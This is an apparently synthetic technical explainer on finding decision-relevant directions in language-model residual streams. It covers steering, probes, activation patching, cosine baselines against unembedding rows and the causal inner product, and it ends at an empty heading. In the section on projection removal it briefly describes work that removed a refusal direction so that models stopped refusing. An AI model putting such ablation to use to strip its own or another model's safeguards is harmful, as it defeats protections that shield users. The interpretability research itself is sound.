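# Identifying decision-relevant directions in language model residual streams

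## Residual streams, output vectors and decision boundaries

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it performs a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers often find that one direction in the space of these vectors predicts what the model is about to do, and that adding this direction during the calculation changes what it does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists such findings for sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, among many others. A direction is decision-relevant if it encodes the choice itself. Some directions that look decision-relevant may only raise the scores of the words that express the choice.

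Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Will you help me complain to my landlord? Answer Yes or No." The model would normally answer "Yes", but after a researcher adds a vector to its internal state, it answers "No". The vector may have shifted the model toward refusing, or it may have raised the score of the word "No" and would do so after any question. To distinguish these cases, the user can reverse the code so that "No" means the assistant will help and "Yes" means it won't. The model should then answer "Yes" if the vector shifts it toward refusing, but still answer "No" if the vector only raises the score of that word.

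*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's judgment, which is its internal assessment, from its verdict, which is the response that expresses that assessment. When a change of instructions makes the verdict less reliable, one cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the judgment changed or the model failed to express it.

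### From the residual stream to the logits

The vectors in question make up the *residual stream*. At each token position the model holds one vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has it, layer $\ell$ performs the update

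$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer can therefore affect the output in two ways. It remains a term in the final sum, and it also enters the input of every later layer, which may compute something new from it.

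At the end of the stack stands the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 rows in one current model family, Qwen3). Write $u_t$ for the row that belongs to token $t$. The model first normalises the final state, an operation written $N$, and then takes the dot product of the result with each row:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot N(h_L).$$

The number $z_t$ is the *logit* of token $t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The *logit gap* between two tokens, $z_a - z_b$, equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at a gap of 2, token $a$ is about 7.4 times as likely as token $b$.

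The final normalisation needs a closer look, because it affects which directions matter. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm, which Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, write as

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot\gamma,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the state, $\gamma$ is a learned list of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first.) One can move $\gamma$ into the unembedding by defining rescaled rows $\bar u_t = u_t\odot\gamma$. The logit then becomes $\sqrt d\,\bar u_t\cdot h/\lVert h\rVert$, plus a fixed bias in models that have one. Since the formula divides the state by its own length, making the final state longer or shorter leaves every logit as it was. Only the angle of the state counts.

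A *token direction* is an unembedding row, a difference between two rows, or a difference between averages of rows. The natural example for the landlord case is $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, because adding it to the final state directly raises the logit of "Yes" relative to that of "No". Averages are useful because a model usually has several tokens for one word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

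### Five operations on directions

The simplest recipe for a direction is the *difference in means*. A researcher runs the model on prompts of two kinds, for instance requests it accepts and requests it refuses, records the residual state at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to read a label from the state. It computes $w\cdot h + c$, where $w$ is the probe's direction, and gives one label when the result is positive and the other when it is negative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains how $w$ can differ from $v$: training adjusts $w$ to classify all the training states as well as possible, whereas $v$ depends only on the two averages. A probe may therefore separate the two groups better. An accurate probe shows that the state and label are correlated. Ferrando,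 Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. Lee and colleagues treat claims about the formation of a representation separately from claims about its use.

*Steering* tests use. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual state,

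$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and looks at what comes out. The multiple $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that too small a strength fails to bring about the behaviour and too large a strength wrecks the model's output. In the simplified model that they analyse, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as $\alpha$ grows and then falls again, while a few tokens end up with all of it.

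*Projection removal* subtracts from a vector its component along some other direction. With $\hat r$ a vector of length one,

$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

and $v'$ is at right angles to $\hat r$. For a whole subspace, one subtracts the component along each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Researchers apply the operation to a steering vector before they add it, and also to the model's own states. Ferrando and colleagues describe a case of the latter kind: Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions, removed that direction from the output of every component, and found that the models no longer refused.

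*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. In the version for a single direction $\hat r$, the researcher takes the state $h$ from the run under study, deletes its component along $\hat r$, and puts in the component from a run on a different prompt, whose state is $\tilde h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r + (\tilde h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

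Here the size of the change comes from a value the model produced on another prompt, whereas in steering the experimenter sets it by choosing $\alpha$.

### The decision boundary and its normal

All five operations concern directions, and a direction matters to a choice only in relation to the place where the choice flips. To make this exact, take two options, such as complying and refusing, and let the *behaviour margin* $m_\ell(h)$ be a number that is positive when the model ends up complying and negative when it ends up refusing, given state $h$ at layer $\ell$. The prompt and the states at the other token positions stay fixed. For a one-token answer the margin is a logit gap, with its sign set by which token stands for complying. For longer replies it could be the log-probability of a complying reply minus that of a refusing one. The *decision boundary* at layer $\ell$ is the set of states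 where the margin is zero:

$$B_\ell = \{\,h : m_\ell(h) = 0\,\}.$$

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a related boundary, the set of prompts for which the two most probable outputs tie. The definition covers every possible output, which gives roughly $10^{169{,}790}$ regions for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and replies of up to 32,768 tokens. Much of the paper is therefore about approximating the boundary by sampling. Using a margin between two chosen options avoids this difficulty. A direction can also cross a boundary defined among residual states rather than prompts.

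Near any state, the gradient of the margin, $n = \nabla m_\ell(h)$, tells how the margin responds to small additions:

$$m_\ell(h+\delta) \approx m_\ell(h) + n\cdot\delta.$$

At a point on the boundary, $n$ is the *local normal*, the vector perpendicular to the boundary there. Among small additions of a given length, the one along $n$ raises the margin most, and one perpendicular to $n$ doesn't change the margin to first order.

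For a one-token choice at the last layer, a short calculation gives the normal. Let token $a$ stand for complying and $b$ for refusing, write $D = \bar u_a - \bar u_b$, and leave out output biases. The margin is $m_L(h) = \sqrt d\,D\cdot h/\lVert h\rVert$. With $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$, its gradient is

$$\nabla m_L(h) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(D - (D\cdot\hat h)\,\hat h\right).$$

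The second term in the bracket removes the component of $D$ along the state, since moving in that direction only lengthens the state, and the normalisation undoes this. On the boundary, $D\cdot h$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the normal is proportional to $D$. At the last layer, the boundary of a Yes/No choice is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two unembedding rows, rescaled by the normalisation weights.

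Zhang and colleagues apply this geometry to conflicting evidence. Each prompt contains sensor readings that point to one activity, such as walking, and a user's claim of another, such as sitting, and the model must answer A, B, C or D. To first order, a change in the state can alter the four letters' logits only through its component in the space spanned by those letters' rows. That space has at most four dimensions, whereas the state's direction can vary in 2,047 to 4,095. The first-order formula was accurate for a last-layer approximation. Across sixteen model-dataset pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual margins ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, even though the added context changed the state by about a third to two thirds of its length.

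Zhang and colleagues then took cases where the model had answered wrongly and added the direction pointing from the user's letter to the correct letter. This reversed 80.2% of 802 wrong answers, while random directions of the same size reversed none. They call the vector the "correct decision direction", but it is still a token direction. It is built from the rows of two letters, and those rows would be the same if the letters stood for other activities. The high success rate is good evidence that the rows govern which letter the model outputs, but much weaker evidence about where or how the model weighs a sensor against a user.

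At earlier layers the rows no longer settle the matter. Let $F$ stand for everything the remaining layers do to the state between layer $\ell$ and the end, so that $m_\ell(h) = m_L(F(h))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla m_\ell(h) = J^{\top}\,\nabla m_L(F(h)),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$, which records how much each coordinate of the final state moves when one nudges each coordinate at layer $\ell$. Because every layer adds to the stream, $J$ is the identity matrix plus a further matrix for what the later layers compute. The identity part hands back the last-layer normal unchanged; that is the direct route. The other part tilts it, and since $F$ is not linear, the tilt depends on the prompt (averages over many prompts are a separate subject).

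The size of the tilt in a given model has to be measured, but the tilt rules out the common shortcut of applying last-layer results to earlier layers. Lee and colleagues observe that the best-known mathematical results tying concept directions to output vectors apply only to the state just before the unembedding. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear separation and the strongest steering effects in the middle layers. A researcher who steers at layer 15 of 28 therefore cannot use those results to argue that the direction there is, or should be, a difference of unembedding rows.

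### A toy model

The smallest case in which the two kinds of direction come apart has a state of three coordinates, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and two answer tokens with rows

$$u_{\text{yes}} = (1,0,0), \qquad u_{\text{no}} = (-1,0,0).$$

There is no normalisation. Between the point where a researcher intervenes and the unembedding sits one layer, which adds $2s$ times the second coordinate to the first. The number $s$ represents the answer format, the rule in the prompt that says which token stands for which choice. It is $+1$ if "Yes" means comply and $-1$ if the format is reversed, so that "No" means comply. The Yes-minus-No gap is then

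$$g = 2(x_1 + 2s\,x_2) = 2x_1 + 4s\,x_2.$$

The margin for complying is the gap itself in the ordinary format and its negative in the reversed one. Since $s^2 = 1$, both cases fit one formula:

$$m = s\,g = 2s\,x_1 + 4x_2.$$

Adding $(0,1,0)$ changes the gap by $+4$ in the ordinary format and by $-4$ in the reversed format, so the margin for complying rises by 4 in both. This effect comes entirely through the later layer. The vector is perpendicular to $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}} = (2,0,0)$ (their cosine similarity is 0), so comparing it with the output rows alone would miss its effect on the answer. Adding $(1,0,0)$ affects the gap only through the direct route, changing it by $+2$ in both formats. This raises the margin for complying by 2 in the ordinary format and lowers it by 2 in the reversed format.

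For example, at the state $(0,-0.5,0)$ the gap is $-2$ in the ordinary format, so the model answers "No", which is a refusal. In the reversed format the gap is $+2$, so the model answers "Yes", which is also a refusal. Adding $(0,1,0)$ changes the answers to "Yes" and "No" respectively, so the model complies in both formats. Adding $(2,0,0)$ to the original state instead makes the answer "Yes" in both formats, so the model complies in the ordinary format but refuses by a wider margin in the reversed format, 6 instead of 2.

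The vector $(0,1,0)$ is a *decision direction*, one that moves the state across the decision boundary whichever token expresses the choice. The vector $(1,0,0)$ is a token direction. Before the layer, the normal of the boundary is $(2,4,0)$ in the ordinary format and $(-2,4,0)$ in the reversed one, so it matches neither vector. Only its first coordinate changes sign with the format. Even an exact gradient computed under one format therefore mixes the choice with the token that expresses it. After the layer, the normal is $(2s,0,0)$, which has only the token component.

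The third coordinate has no effect on the output, but it could still correlate with the choice. If the requests the model accepts in some dataset happen to be longer, and $x_3$ tracks length, a probe might predict compliance quite well from $x_3$, even though steering along $(0,0,1)$ would not change the output.

Real models are less tidy. The instruction that sets the format reaches the later layers through attention, and those layers respond nonlinearly, so one vector may act as a decision direction at one strength or on one kind of prompt and not on another. The directions that researchers extract are also unlikely to be pure. Two mixed vectors in the toy model give an idea of the trouble:

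| Vector added | Change in Yes-minus-No gap, "Yes" = comply | Change in Yes-minus-No gap, "No" = comply | Change in margin for complying, "No" = comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | +10 | −6 | +6 |
| (3, 1, 0) | +10 | +2 | −2 |

In the ordinary format, $(1,2,0)$ and $(3,1,0)$ each raise both the gap and the margin by $10$. In the reversed format, the first still moves the model toward complying, but the second moves it away.

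### One answer format

Most of the theory of steering does not help with such a pair, because it describes a setting in which the two cannot differ. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a concept is a set of tokens, such as all lowercase letters, and the researcher adds the steering vector right before the output matrix. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the dot product of the difference-in-means vector with a token's row of that matrix equals, up to a constant shared by all tokens, the average log-probability of the token after contexts that show the concept minus its average after contexts that do not. The vector's effect is then just to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. They treat concepts as token sets deliberately, to isolate the influence of steering strength. They grant that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of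 tokens, and willingness to help a tenant with a letter surely does not.

The same confusion can enter an experiment even when the researcher doesn't assume it. Suppose a researcher collects states from prompts that all use the ordinary format, and that in the toy model the complying states average $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and the refusing ones $(-0.5, -1, 0)$. The difference in means is $(1,2,0)$. The second coordinate comes from the choice, but the first comes from the word the model was about to produce, because every complying state in the sample was also about to yield "Yes". A larger sample would not remove this first coordinate. Steering under the same format would not reveal the problem either, since $(3,1,0)$, which is mostly token push, would have scored just as well. As long as the format stays fixed, the model complies exactly when it answers "Yes", so behaviour alone cannot separate the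 choice from the token.

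## Measuring how far a direction points at output tokens

When behavioural tests cannot separate the choice from the token, a researcher can compare a direction with the unembedding rows of the words that express the choice. This check uses the output weights and needs no answers from the model. It covers only the direct route, so it would miss a vector like $(0,1,0)$ in the toy model. There are also several ways to measure the direct route, and they can give quite different results for the same vector.

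### Cosines with one token or two

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(v,u_t)=\frac{v\cdot u_t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_t\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Someone who suspects that a refusal vector merely promotes the word "No" might compute the cosine similarity between that vector and the unembedding matrix's row for "No".

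Comparing a direction with a single unembedding row can mislead, because a logit matters only relative to other logits and the rows have a large part in common. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.518 between a model's unembedding rows and their average. If the rows are otherwise unrelated, two rows picked at random have a cosine of about 0.27 (0.518 squared). A vector close to the average row will look aligned with "No", "Yes" and "banana" alike. Adding it raises most logits by similar amounts, so the probabilities change little. *Centring* corrects for this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing any lengths.

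The comparison should also use the rescaled rows $\bar u_t$, which include the final normalisation's gains. Zhang and colleagues call them effective unembedding vectors. Using the raw rows instead can give a very different cosine. Suppose the raw row difference is $(1,-1)$ and the vector is $(1,1)$, which gives a cosine of 0. With gains of $(3,1)$, the effective difference is $(3,-1)$ and the cosine is about 0.45. In models with LayerNorm, researchers also subtract the average of each effective row's entries from that row. They can fold in the gains and centre the rows in either order before computing the lengths.

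For a choice between two words, the natural comparison is with a row difference. If several tokens can express each option, one takes the difference between two averages:

$$D_{A,B}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\bar u_a-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\bar u_b .$$

Here $A$ might contain "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and $B$ the same variants of "No". The common part of the rows cancels, so centring makes no difference.

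A contrast can also miss important changes in the model's output. A vector can raise "Yes" relative to "No" while making both less likely than "Sorry". With averaged sets, it can raise one spelling and lower another, leaving the average unchanged even though the model's most likely answer changes. The contrast covers only the tokens that the researcher thought of, which is a serious gap when a refusal can open in dozens of ways.

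*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) measured such a contrast using difference-in-means vectors that switch a model from calling one software tool to calling another. It took the cosine between each vector and the difference between the effective rows of the two tools' first tokens, for 198 pairs of tools per model. The average cosine was 0.12 to 0.24 in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, and 0.07 to 0.12 in base models, which have not. Random directions averaged 0.013. The comparison excluded pairs whose names begin with the same token, because their row difference is zero. The paper also repeated the check with sums of raw rows over each complete tool name.

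These vectors align with the output tokens far more than expected by chance, but the component along the target tool's first-token direction has only 7–17% of the vector's length, or 0.5–3% of its squared length. Either result alone could mislead readers about whether the vectors are token directions, and neither shows how much the token component contributes to the switch.

### Spans, and the response of the whole vocabulary

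When there are no obvious candidate words, researchers often search the whole vocabulary for the nearest row:

$$c_{\max}(v)=\max_t\,\cos(v,\bar u_t).$$

The search always returns a token, because one of the 150,000 has to rank first. That token may be a rare fragment unrelated to the choice, and a vector that moderately affects thirty refusal words may not be especially close to any single token.

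To handle several tokens together, one can ask how much of a vector lies in the space that their rows span. Stack the $k$ chosen rows into a matrix $U_k$, and assume that none of them is a combination of the others. The share of squared length in the span is

$$\rho_k(v)=\frac{\lVert Pv\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2},\qquad P=U_k^{\top}(U_kU_k^{\top})^{-1}U_k .$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the span, so removing the projection with the same $P$ leaves a remainder that doesn't directly change any of the $k$ logits. The share of the vector that lies in the span rises with every token added, whether or not the token is relevant. It also counts movement that raises all $k$ logits equally, which doesn't favour any option. The span of the differences between the rows avoids this second problem and has one fewer dimension.

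As more tokens are included, the span of their unembedding rows eventually fills the whole residual stream space. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs only 4,096 linearly independent rows for this, and its vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. If the rows span the space, $W_Uv = 0$ only when $v = 0$, so no nonzero vector is orthogonal to every row. A claim that a direction is "orthogonal to the output tokens" therefore needs to specify which tokens. Many directions are orthogonal to the rows for "Yes" and "No", since those two rows leave $d-2$ of the $d$ dimensions free.

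A vector that isn't perpendicular to the rows can still fail to affect the output. If it points in the same direction as the final state, adding it only lengthens that state, and the normalisation removes the added length. Whether a given vector points in that direction depends on the prompt, because the final state does.

Exact orthogonality to the vocabulary is out of reach, but directions differ greatly in how strongly the vocabulary responds to them. *Singular value decomposition* measures this. Let $\tilde W$ be the matrix of effective, centred rows. The decomposition gives $d$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors $r_i$ in the residual space, each with a singular value $s_i\geq 0$, such that

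$$\lVert\tilde Wv\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i^2\,(r_i\cdot v)^2 .$$

The left-hand side adds up the squared changes in all the logits, after removing the change they share. A vector along an $r_i$ with a large singular value moves many logits a long way. One along an $r_i$ with a tiny singular value moves hardly any, and such directions make up the low-readout subspace. Dividing by what a random direction of the same length would do on average gives a convenient score:

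$$R(v)=\frac{\lVert\tilde Wv\rVert^2/\lVert v\rVert^2}{\frac1d\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

A score of 1 is average, and a score near 0 means the unembedding maps the vector to very small logit changes. But the score weights all tokens equally. If a vector raises "Yes" by 5 logits, lowers "No" by 5 and barely changes anything else, its squared changes add up to about 50. A vector that moves each of 152,000 logits up or down by 0.1 has a total of 1,520, about thirty times as much, but it can change the Yes/No gap by at most 0.2. A vector with a low $R$ can therefore still change the answer when the choice is between two words.

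### Chance levels

Each of these numbers should be compared with the score of an arbitrary direction. The simplest reference is a direction drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions. Its cosine with a fixed vector has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The average absolute cosine is slightly lower than the standard deviation, about $0.8/\sqrt d$. On average, a fraction $k/d$ of the random direction's squared length lies in a fixed $k$-dimensional span.

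The largest cosine over a vocabulary is a different matter, because it is the best of many draws. Among $V$ independent random rows, the maximum is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above zero:

$$c_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}} .$$

With 256,000 tokens this is five standard deviations. Typical model sizes give these levels:

| Model | $d$ | $V$ | Typical cosine | Share in the span of 4 tokens | Largest cosine over the vocabulary |
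|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 256,000 | 0.021 | 0.17% | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.016 | 0.10% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.016 | 0.10% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 152,000 | 0.014 | 0.08% | 0.07 |

A cosine of 0.10 is well above chance in all four models if the word was chosen in advance, but a random vector would get the same cosine with the nearest of 256,000 tokens. Similarly, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 24% of its squared length in the span of 1,000 tokens, so a share of 24% is no higher than chance.

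*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) provides a check on the formula, though on the input side. Its steering tokens are trained vectors that act as extra words in the prompt. For tokens that set the output language, the nearest word embedding was the name of the language, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.52. For a token that means "and", the nearest cosine was about 0.09 to 0.10 in Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B, which the paper calls effectively near-random. The formula gives roughly 0.08 for both models, so that description seems fair. The high cosines for the language tokens are less surprising than they look, because each of these vectors was initialized to the average embedding of the words in its instruction.

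These formulas assume that directions are spread evenly, but real states and rows are not, as the 0.518 for uncentred rows showed. Residual states cluster around a few common directions, and differences between their averages tend to lie along the directions in which the states vary most. Two such differences can therefore be similar for reasons unrelated to the concepts the researcher wanted to isolate.

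*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured the size of this effect for emotion directions in a speech model. When the paper built the directions from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. It then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with directions from the other five. The two estimates of anger had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had 0.60. The two estimates of happiness had 0.60, while happiness and surprise had 0.59. A cosine of 0.60 is therefore about as high as the cosine between two estimates of the same emotion, so it can't show which emotion a direction stands for, even though the chance level is only one or two hundredths. For sadness, however, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.58 higher than the cosine with its nearest neighbour.

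A comparison with output tokens needs similar controls. One can shuffle the labels on the recorded states and recompute the difference in means many times to see how large a cosine with $u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}$ arises by chance. The shuffled vectors contain no information about the choice, but they tend to lie along the same high-variance directions as the real one. One can also keep the real vector and replace "Yes" and "No" with unrelated pairs of equally common words. Comparing the real vector with a second one computed from fresh prompts gives an idea of how high a cosine could be, given the noise in the estimate.

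### Small cosines with large effects

A cosine well above its baseline shows that a vector is aligned with a token contrast. It doesn't show how much the vector does, because dividing by the lengths removes the steering strength. The direct change in the logit gap, before normalisation, is the plain dot product:

$$v\cdot D=\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert D\rVert\cos(v,D).$$

If a steering vector of length 50 has a cosine of 0.05 with a row difference of length 2, only 0.25% of the vector's squared length lies along the row difference. The vector still moves the logit gap between the two words by $50\times2\times0.05=5$, which multiplies the odds between them by about 148.

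RMSNorm then rescales this by multiplying the state by $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and dividing it by its length. If the final state has length 200 and the added vector is perpendicular to it, the new length is about 206, and the 5 becomes about 1.6 logits. The original gap also shrinks by 3%. The same vector would have a larger effect if the final state were shorter.

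The same arithmetic applies to random vectors. At length 50, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically moves this gap by $100/64$, or about 1.6 logits before normalisation. Long steering vectors therefore shift the gap even when their direction is random, so the direct effect needs a control with random vectors of the same length. A cosine of 0.05 is also a poor reason to dismiss the direct effect.

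### An inner product that fits the output

There is a deeper objection to cosines: they depend on coordinates that training doesn't determine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make the argument for the final state after normalisation; call it $x=N(h_L)$. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $b$, and replace every row and every state as follows:

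$$u_t\rightarrow Au_t+b,\qquad x\rightarrow A^{-\top}x .$$

The matrix in the second replacement cancels the matrix in the first in every dot product, and $b$ adds the same amount to all the logits, so the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends on rows and states only through those probabilities, so its value is the same in the old and new coordinates.

Angles between directions can change even when the model's output does not. Suppose the row differences for two concepts are $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so their cosine is $(4-1)/5=0.6$. If we halve the first coordinate of every row and double the first coordinate of every state, the output stays the same, but the differences become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with a cosine of 0. The gain $\gamma$ is a common example, since we can leave it with the state or fold it into the rows. There is less freedom to rescale before the normalisation,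 because the normalisation depends on the state's Euclidean length.

A change of coordinates transforms a steering vector the same way it transforms a state, so the vector's dot product with a row difference, and therefore the logit shift, doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen. The cosine does depend on them, because it also involves the lengths of the two vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that "concepts are directions" is a family of claims, which differ in what representations they treat as the same.

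Park and colleagues use concepts to choose an inner product. A concept is something that can vary in isolation, such as the gender or the language of a word, and is identified by pairs that differ only in that respect, like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable. A *causal inner product* is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

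Finding such an inner product concept by concept would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token drawn evenly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. From this they obtain a family of candidates, of which they use the simplest. With $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows,

$$\langle D_1,D_2\rangle_C=D_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}D_2 .$$

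If $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, this gives $4/4-1/1=0$ for $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. Halving the first coordinate was the right change for this covariance because it gives the rows the same variance in every direction. This operation is called *whitening*.

The inner product also links two directions that the same concept has. On the output side there is the row difference $D$, which works as a probe: $D\cdot x$ is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". On the intervention side there is the vector to add to the state so that gender changes and separable concepts do not. Under the assumptions, that vector is

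$$\lambda=\Sigma^{-1}D .$$

For the row difference $D=(2,1)$, the direction is $(0.5,1)$. Adding this direction raises the first contrast by 2 and leaves the second, $(2,-1)$, unchanged. Adding $D$ itself would raise the first contrast by 5 and the second by 3.

A moderate or low cosine therefore does not rule out a vector that only promotes tokens. In the example, $(0.5,1)$ only promotes one word over another through the output rows, yet its ordinary cosine with the row difference is 0.8. If the variances of the rows differed by a factor of 100 instead of 4, the cosine between such a vector and its row difference could be as low as 0.2.

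The corrected comparison between a steering vector and a row difference follows from the same change of coordinates:

$$\cos_C(v,D)=\frac{v\cdot D}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}\,\sqrt{D^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}D}} .$$

The formula uses $\Sigma$ for the steering vector and its inverse for the row difference, because the two transform in opposite ways under a change of coordinates. For $(0.5,1)$ and $(2,1)$, the result is 1. The first square root is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that $v$ causes. The formula therefore compares the change in one chosen logit gap with the spread of changes across all the logits.

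### Evidence and objections

Park and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction from word pairs, leaving out one pair at a time, and projected the left-out pair onto that direction. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the left-out pairs projected much more strongly than 100,000 random pairs did. Most concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but those of related concepts, such as the language pairs, were not.

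The ordinary inner product did fairly well in Llama 2, which was unexpected. One suggested explanation is that initialisation or training may favour rows with similar variance in all directions. The causal inner product still did better. For example, word frequency had high cosine similarity with many concepts separable from it under the ordinary inner product, but much lower similarity under the causal one. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal one still captured them.

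They also steered the final state. After the context "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector $\Sigma^{-1}D$ at increasing strength made "queen" the most likely word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king", as the theory predicts.

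The theory rests on two strong conditions. There must be enough separable concepts to span the whole space, and a concept's value must be readable from the output word. The second condition fits decisions poorly, because the theory would assign the same choice opposite directions when the answer format reverses. The need for single-token pairs is also a practical restriction, since Llama 2 splits even "princess" into two tokens. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical post, points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness in this framework.

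The conditions allow a family of inner products with $d$ free parameters, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring the simple choice $\Sigma^{-1}$. Park and colleagues also do not cover intermediate layers. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops a different geometry for probing and steering at the output, but it too leaves those layers to future work.

The sharpest criticism is that near-zero cosines also appear for concepts that should fail the test. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* repeats experiments from a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchies such as mammal and animal, but substitutes concepts of this kind. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Arbitrary categories that mixed toasters with penguins showed the same pattern, and so did the animal categories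 when a random, untrained matrix replaced the unembedding. If the space had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening would make all the unembedding rows exactly orthogonal, regardless of what the tokens meant. With fewer dimensions it does so approximately, and random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly orthogonal.

Lee and colleagues accept that this weakens the evidence from orthogonality. A causal cosine near 0 between two concepts is very weak evidence unless made-up concepts score higher. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about coordinates, which is algebraic, or the results that had their own controls. In those results, the word pairs did better than random pairs, and the gender vector didn't change capitalisation.

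Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, object on different grounds. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. In their example, three independent concepts each flip the sign of one coordinate in a three-dimensional space, and a model has to represent them in two dimensions, where no inner product can make all three orthogonal. If a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, some will therefore overlap, and steering along one of these will disturb others.

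Whether whitening helps in practice seems to depend on the model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of some 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in three models, then tried to predict the changes from cosines between steering directions. Raw cosines explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of five alternatives explained 23%. Whitened cosines predicted best in the two Gemma models, while raw cosines predicted best in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the error is unavoidable because a cosine is the same in both directions, whereas 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering toward thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure reduced thoroughness. These cosines compare steering vectors with one another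 rather than with tokens, but the results are a reason not to treat any similarity score as a forecast of behaviour.

### Reasoning vectors, layer by layer

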